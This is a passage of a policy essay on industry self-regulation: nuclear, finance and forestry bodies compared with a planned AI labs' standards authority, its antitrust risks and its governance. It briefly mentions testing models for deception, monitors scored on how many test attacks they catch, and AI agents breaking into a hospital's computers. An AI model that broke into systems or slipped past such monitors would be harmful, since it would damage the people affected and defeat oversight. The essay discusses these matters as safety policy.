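Even together, the two bodies did not prevent every serious failure. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the NRC estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. A month later, the NRC's assessment for the preceding year still placed the plant among the best. The National Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has also faulted INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and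 has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

The regulator's strength can also change. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) reports that several developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. Participants in its discussion suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator. INPO has a practical reason to do so, because companies take its warnings less seriously if they doubt that the NRC will act on them.

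### Finance: compulsory membership

The labs' planned standards body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbroking firms. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor dates from 1939, after Congress had allowed brokers to regulate themselves under government supervision. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only one, so a brokerage that dislikes a rule cannot leave and stay in business.

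FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers and what records they keep. It must submit each proposed rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, which publishes it for public comment. Significant rules usually need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

FINRA's staff inspect firms and can bring disciplinary cases, which can lead to fines, suspensions, lifetime bans for individuals and expulsion for firms. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty in FINRA's history. It found that Robinhood had given customers misleading information, suffered severe outages and let unsuitable customers make risky trades. The penalty was large enough to matter, but it fell on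 a newcomer rather than an established Wall Street firm.

FINRA gets its funding from the companies it regulates, but public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this safeguard can weaken if the public members develop conflicts of interest. A retired bank executive, for example, might count as a public member while still sharing the views of former colleagues.

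FINRA's best-known failures involved two enormous frauds, run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Its examiners visited Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering that he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. Madoff had also held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argued that it had authority over his brokerage but not over the investment advice business where the fraud took place. This partly excuses FINRA, and the SEC, which did have that authority, also missed the fraud. Stanford sold fraudulent certificates of deposit, and a review commissioned by FINRA's own board found that staff had received credible warnings years before his business collapsed.

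Critics also say, more generally, that FINRA leaves too many dishonest brokers in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs soon found work at another firm. The data came from FINRA's public register of brokers, so critics could use FINRA's own records as evidence against it. INPO's critics could not do the same, because its grades are confidential.

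Compulsory membership also creates a legal problem. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would put the firm out of business, and the judges doubted that a private body could do that on its own. An AI self-regulatory organisation with the power to keep a lab off the market would raise the same question.

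In 2004 the SEC also began supervising the largest investment banks through a voluntary programme in which they assessed many of their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other banks had failed to foresee how a sharp fall in house prices would hurt them. The contrast with FINRA is imperfect because the programme covered the solvency of whole banks, which is harder to supervise than the conduct of brokers. But the National Commission cites the programme as a warning against letting self-policing replace government oversight.

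### Forestry: critics with votes of their own

In the 1980s environmental groups organised boycotts of tropical timber to save rainforests. Companies responded with a confusing variety of claims that their wood was sustainable. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, offered a way to check these claims. It sets standards for managing forests, and accredited certifiers inspect a company's land. Products from forests that pass can carry the FSC label.

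The sociologist Tim Bartley argues in *Certifying Forests and Factories* (2003) that governments and campaigners turned to certification after public regulation had failed, and that it was not simply a corporate invention to repair reputations. In 1992 Austria passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber. Indonesia and Malaysia objected that it violated international trade rules and threatened to retaliate, so Austria withdrew the requirement and put money into private certification instead. Charitable foundations also paid environmental groups to build the new system. Campaigners therefore gained a governance body partly because trade rules had blocked the law that some of them wanted, and because funders outside the timber industry were willing to pay for it.

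Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so companies cannot pass a rule by themselves. This gives non-profit groups a far stronger position than they had at the Partnership on AI, where companies could ignore the guidance.

But votes inside FSC would have mattered little if nobody had wanted its label, so campaigners put pressure on shops. In 1999, after protests organised by the Rainforest Action Network, the American chain Home Depot promised to give preference to certified wood. A timber company that didn't care about FSC's opinion now risked losing one of its largest customers if its wood wasn't certified.

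The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in 1994 as an alternative to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its members at first reported on their own compliance, much as chemical companies did. As buyers and campaigners compared the two schemes, the industry's version added outside audits and brought people from outside the industry onto its board. FSC thus influenced companies that never joined it. But the industry scheme also let those companies call their wood certified without accepting rules that environmental groups had helped write, and schemes started by industry or landowners now certify much more forest than FSC does.

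The evidence on whether certification protects forests is mixed. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) compared certified and uncertified logging areas in Indonesia and found that FSC certification reduced deforestation. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no detectable effect in Mexico. In a later book, *Rules without Rights* (2018), Bartley argues that private rules seldom bypass the state as their supporters hoped. For instance, a certifier can ask an Indonesian timber company to respect a village's land claim, but the government that licenses the company may not recognise that claim.

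Greenpeace International, an early supporter of the FSC, left in 2018 because it thought the label no longer guaranteed enough protection, especially in countries with weak government. Companies choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier may lose business to a more lenient one. The labs' auditors have the same incentive to be lenient under the White House Accord.

### Which features made a difference

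The table compares Responsible Care in its early form with the three other bodies.

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | FSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | Brokers, under federal law | Environmental and social groups with some companies |
| Outside seats | None on the association's board | Advisory council without a vote | Majority of the board | Two of three voting chambers |
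| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams from INPO and other operators | FINRA's staff | Certifiers that companies pay |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Fines, bans and expulsion | Loss of the label |
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Hardly, because of insurance | No, if it deals with the public | Yes, or it can join a rival |
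| State backing | None for the codes | NRC can close a plant | SEC supervises it and approves rules | Little |
| Measured effect | Members cut pollution no faster than others | Safety improved, but every operator belonged | No comparable group outside it | Less deforestation in Indonesia, no effect found in Mexico |

The bodies that had real power over companies could inspect them and impose penalties that companies could not escape by leaving. These penalties did not have to come from a law; nuclear operators faced them partly from their insurer, and some timber companies faced them from Home Depot. Responsible Care had neither inspections nor unavoidable penalties, and the Frontier Model Forum has neither now.

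An industry body can discipline its members without giving outsiders a vote, as INPO did with Philadelphia Electric. But INPO pursued a goal its members already shared, which was to avoid another meltdown and keep their plants open. It was never going to question whether the country should have nuclear power. Environmental groups had seats in FSC, so they could put their own aims into its rules, such as protecting old forests, though they could not force every company to follow them. Safety advocates who want labs to take more precautions might therefore gain from a body like INPO, but those who want labs to stop building more capable models would need votes of their own and a way to keep companies from moving to a less strict scheme.

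A regulator has to remain willing to act, because voluntary measures by industry can persuade it not to. The National Commission describes how American power companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Political opposition had already stalled regulation, so the plan may not have changed the outcome, but it did give the agency a respectable reason to do nothing.

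The Commission also thought that a safety body should not lobby for its industry. It wanted oil companies to set up an institute like INPO outside the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group with a long record of opposing safety rules. The companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the trade group. The Frontier Model Forum does better on this point because it has a policy against lobbying, although most of its directors work on policy for their companies.

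AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Because of regulation, nuclear operators seldom competed for customers, and their reactors used a few well-known designs. An engineer from one company could therefore inspect another's plant without learning much that would help her employer win business. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model would learn a great deal. The Commission foresaw the same difficulty for oil companies, which guard their drilling technology. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid part of this problem, but they would need enough staff and high enough pay to keep up with the labs.

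AI labs are less exposed to one another's accidents than nuclear plant operators are. If OpenAI's agents break into a hospital's computers, legislators may restrict every lab, but OpenAI's customers may also move to Anthropic. Several labs called for rules after the July attack on Hugging Face, so the shared threat does exist. It would be stronger if an insurer or a regulator made every lab pay when one was careless.

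These four cases cannot prove which feature mattered most. Researchers have studied these industries because their self-regulatory bodies were unusually prominent or produced unusually good data, while many smaller schemes have disappeared without being studied. The features also occur together: FINRA has compulsory membership, public directors, inspectors and a government supervisor, so it is impossible to tell from its record how much each one contributed.

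The effects of AI self-regulation would also be hard to measure. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a law made both members and non-members report what they released. No comparable record covers AI developers, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Regulators can count emergency shutdowns at a nuclear plant and treat a rise as a warning. They could also count break-ins by AI agents, but nobody knows whether fewer break-ins would mean a lower risk of the far worse accidents that safety advocates fear.

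## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the charge that it shuts out competitors

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. According to a summary by three experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, labs would submit each new model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States.

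By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a private body instead, with no government agency behind it. Nothing would force Google to stay in it, whereas brokerages have to belong to FINRA. It might still hurt companies that never joined, as its critics fear.

### How the government dropped out

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). Stan writes that the order did not win enough support inside the administration.

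The White House then told the three labs to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. Meta and Nvidia, which opposed the plan, could therefore keep the government out by continuing to disagree.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body even before Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with the other two labs on such a body and that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly all other details of the plan come from unnamed sources.

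| Date in 2026 | What was happening | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Hassabis proposed a body under government supervision | Hassabis himself |
| 17 July | The White House was reviewing a similar plan | Bloomberg |
| Before 12 September | The three labs were discussing a standards body | Unnamed people |
| 15 September | The three labs were working on one | OpenAI |
| 24 September | The labs planned to launch it without government oversight | Unnamed people |

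The Information reported that the labs hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a tentative name, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some websites have since described it as already operating, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

The government could still return, and some of the labs' representatives remain optimistic about a future relationship with it. In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to consult companies and public interest groups and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, close to the Authority's own target date.

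### What the Authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned tasks. The Authority would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how the labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and labs

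The last two tasks would fill gaps in the White House Accord, which left each lab to define "robust" controls and choose its own auditor. If the Authority ruled that a robust monitor must catch 99 per cent of test attacks (an invented figure), a journalist could ask each lab what percentage its monitor catches. But the labs would also be deciding what their own promises mean and who is fit to audit them, and they could set the standards to match what they already do.

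The working group has not agreed whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members think the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to run additional tests. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives of the Authority. A shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people,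 so the list is better evidence of the kind of leader the labs want than of who will lead. They seem to want someone both parties in Washington would take seriously.

The three labs already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They may need another body because Meta, which opposes the plan, has a seat on the Forum's board, or because the Forum has never tested a member's model. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

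### How a shared standard can hurt rivals

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Imagine a market leader that makes a product for $8 and sells it for $10. A safety rule adds 10 cents to its costs and $1 to those of its small rivals. The rivals have to charge more, and the market price rises to $10.50. The leader now earns $2.40 on each sale instead of $2, so its profits rise if it sells about as much as before. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, or lose money first as it would in a price war.

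An AI audit would work somewhat differently, because its price would not depend on how much a lab sells. Once a small lab has paid for the audit, serving another customer costs no more than before, so the lab has less reason to raise its prices. The harm comes when a lab cannot afford the audit and gives up, or when investors decide not to fund a new lab.

Legislators can protect the smallest companies with a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, for example, puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The table applies California's threshold to a hypothetical audit that costs $20 million a year.

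| Company's annual revenue | Cost if every company needs an audit | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $200 million | 10% | Nothing |

The threshold removes the burden from the smallest company, but a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would owe $20 million it had not owed the year before. A levy proportional to revenue would avoid this jump. If every company paid 0.1 per cent of its revenue into a common fund for audits, the largest lab in the table would pay $65 million and the smallest $200,000.

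Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A company with few customers could publish the weights of a model that helps people attack power stations, and an exemption based on revenue would let it do so without an audit. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem, but it may apply to a small company that has built a very capable model and can't afford the tests.

The Authority seems likely to choose a threshold of this second kind. Li reports that the working group does not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, but that the Authority's standards might cover their models later if those models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks used to decide this, so its founders would have a say in which of their competitors have to pay for tests, and when.

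An exemption might not protect a small company if its customers wanted proof of safety. A bank could decide to buy only from labs that meet the Authority's standards, much as Home Depot came to prefer certified wood. An exempt company would then have to pay for an audit or lose the bank's business.

### Cartels, moats and capture

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, and Cohere signed the White House commitments and then scored poorly on them. But his questions are still good ones, and a revenue threshold does not resolve them, because the companies it exempts still have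 no part in writing the rules.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has called the danger "moat digging", meaning that labs allowed to coordinate may do so to keep rivals out. His suspicion matters more than most because the FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the legislation that Amodei wants rather than the Authority. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he said it would create "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He expected long queues for model approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same rules. After Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes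 his reasoning that the fixed costs are manageable for a big lab with a single family of models, but not for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks's point about custom models would apply equally to a private standard. A lab that sells one family of models might need one audit, while a consultancy that adapts 40 small models for hospitals and factories might need 40, which at $500,000 each would cost the same $20 million. But safety advocates have long warned about small models too, especially ones anyone can download and alter. A sensible rule would exempt a model that sorts hospital appointments and cover one that designs viruses, even if both came from small companies.

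Writers on the American right have made the broader case against Amodei's proposals. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give those companies a reason to want rules that open-weight developers find hard to meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. Both articles infer motive from who would benefit, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

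President Trump reversed the argument by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies by citing the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry, "as a rule", acquires its own regulation. On this view, the labs are asking for rules because they expect to gain from them. Stigler's claim, like Fligstein and McAdam's, describes only a tendency.

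"Cartel" and "moat" are also different accusations. Members of a cartel agree to compete less with each other, which often helps companies outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all slowed down, Cohere would have time to catch up, but customers would lose out by waiting longer for better models. A moat would hurt Cohere because it keeps outsiders from competing. A testing standard could be a moat but is not much like a cartel. An agreement to slow down is much more like a cartel, and it would also become a moat if it bound the companies that were behind.

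### What the labs say in reply

Anthropic mainly answers that it tries to burden the leaders more than anyone else. A post archived by The Code, probably by Amodei, points out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic has asked for stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. Anthropic would also prefer an agreement on pace to slow only the best models, not companies that are catching up. The post argues that this would hurt the leading labs' business.

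The exemption is a good answer for small companies, and it also weakens the charge that a slowdown would protect the leading labs from competition. It does less for a company that is about to catch up. Amodei wants regulation to cover every American frontier lab, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. That makes sense for safety, because a dangerous model from a newcomer is as dangerous as one from Google. But a challenger would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor, when it might have a twentieth of a leading lab's revenue.

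Amodei also describes a way to spread safety practices that puts very little burden on smaller companies. In remarks quoted by Zvi, he says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This can work without a standards body, but only on companies that want to hire the same people.

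Hassabis has argued that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. He is probably right about the cost, but he was describing a body that the government would supervise. The case for industry funding is weaker if nobody supervises the body.

OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. They want shared safety standards that let companies use different methods, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This flexibility could help competitors a good deal. An open-weight developer cannot monitor how people use its model after they download it, so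 a standard that required such monitoring would shut it out. If the standard specified the result rather than the method, the developer might be able to comply by removing dangerous material from the training data instead. But a flexible standard is also easier to satisfy on paper.

Altman and Brockman also want standards that keep cautious companies from losing out to less cautious ones. A standard can do that only by making carelessness more expensive, so it is meant to raise rivals' costs somewhat. The fifth test is therefore whether the standard adds enough safety to justify its cost and whether competitors can afford to comply.

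On present evidence, the Authority would cost most competitors little at first, because its early evaluations would not cover them and compliance would be voluntary. It is therefore premature to say that it shuts out rivals by raising their costs. Critics have a much stronger complaint about who writes the rules, since the labs have announced no seat for Cohere, open-weight developers or any other challenger.

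### What antitrust law already allows

American antitrust law leaves competitors considerable room to agree on standards. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The 1988 Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* shows how a standards body can go wrong. A private association publishes a model electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on approving plastic tubing, a competitor to steel, for electrical wires in buildings. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their fees and told them how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic tubing failed by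 394 votes to 390.

A maker of plastic tubing sued Allied Tube and won. Allied Tube argued that the law protected its conduct because it had only been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. It accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if experts decide on the merits and the procedures keep members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

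If the Authority's founders held all the votes, they could pass a standard without packing a meeting with supporters. A testing standard would probably survive a lawsuit if independent experts wrote it, published it with reasons and opened it to appeal. A competitor could more easily challenge a standard that three labs wrote in private and that ruled out open weights.

Since 2004, a federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, has limited the damages that a standards organisation may have to pay, provided that the organisation notifies the government and has open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The Act does not protect the companies that take part, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection in existing laws as only partial. The Act still gives the labs a selfish reason to let challengers in, because an Authority that excluded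 them might not qualify for the limit on damages.

The labs were worried about antitrust law before anyone proposed the Authority. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside labs that working with competitors might attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators what safety coordination they would permit. A writer for Lawfare has suggested that the FTC and the Department of Justice could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, even if Congress did nothing. Such a promise would help with shared tests and warnings about dangerous flaws.

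### Why an agreement to slow down is different

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that none of them would train a more capable model before July. Customers would have to wait for better models, and switching among the three would not help. Holland & Knight points out that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. A second Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

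Good intentions might not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei (2026) makes a somewhat similar claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The labs could reply that they would still compete on price and service, and that a temporary limit on one dangerous activity is far narrower than a ban on bidding. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

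Amodei has therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing frontier labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The request is narrow because it covers pace rather than prices or customers. However, pace is one of the main ways these labs compete, so even a narrow waiver would permit a large restraint on competition.

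A promise from the FTC not to sue would only partly protect the labs, because state attorneys general, customers and competitors can bring their own antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress could protect the labs from all of these suits. It could also attach conditions that would make the waiver hard to use to shut out competitors, such as an expiry date, a government official at every meeting and a ban on restraining companies that are behind.

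The labs would also have to check that everyone was keeping the agreement. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks, from outside, like one answering users' questions. Each lab would want proof that the others had stopped, but antitrust lawyers would not want them to inspect each other. The Authority or an outside evaluator could inspect each lab and report only whether it had complied. This would be a useful job for the Authority, although none of the reports says the labs have planned it.

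### The other four tests

The Authority does not yet exist, so the remaining tests can only show whether the plan leans toward protecting the leading labs or giving safety advocates leverage, and what outsiders should look for when the labs publish a charter.

| Test | What the reports suggest | What is unknown | How the plan leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The three labs formed the working group and are considering its leaders | Who votes, who pays, and whether the founders can dismiss the chief executive or block a rule | Entrenchment |
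| What does it demand, and do members comply? | Standards for tests before release, incident reports and auditors | How strict the standards are, and what happens to a member that breaks one | Unknown |
| What does it do to legislation? | The White House wanted industry consensus before it acted | Whether legislators would copy the standards into law or use them as a reason to wait | Either way |
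| Can safety advocates use it? | METR's chief executive was a possible adviser, and incident reports could supply evidence | Whether the reports would be public, and whether outsiders could file a complaint | Some chance of leverage |

The first test could still change how the others should be read. If Barnes became an adviser without a vote, the labs could cite her presence to answer critics and ignore her advice. If she or another outsider could publish test results without the labs' consent, the Authority would give safety advocates a power that the Frontier Model Forum has never given them.

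The labs have made it harder for themselves to argue that legislation can wait. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", so opponents of a bill cannot easily quote him to show that the Authority is enough. Legislators who want to do nothing could still argue that the Authority's existence makes a law unnecessary, even if its founders disagree.

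Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy published their article for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, when a supervised body still seemed likely. Much of their advice applies even more strongly to a private body. They warn that labs currently grant access to their models at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time, so a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the labs let it see. They also consider the science of testing frontier models unsettled. A lab's certificate may mean little a few months later if the lab has changed the model since.

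They also warn that a body holding every lab's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. A private Authority would need to protect those findings without also hiding ordinary failures. Allied governments may be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body, and the public may not trust one that tests for the dangers companies worry about but ignores public concerns such as jobs and privacy.

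Their first recommendation is to separate three jobs from the start, in both structure and funding: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building testing tools, and running evaluations. They say AI companies should not fund the first, and compare labs that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The reported plan for the Authority comes close to the opposite, because a body that the labs created would define their commitments, set the qualifications for their auditors and perhaps test their models.

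The labs could adopt the recommendation without abandoning the plan. They could leave the definitions to an organisation with other donors, which METR's fundraising suggests is possible, and spend their own money on shared testing tools that any evaluator could use. The tools would also help competitors who fear the Authority. If they cut the price of the hypothetical audit from $20 million to $2 million, a company with $200 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on the audit instead of 10 per cent.
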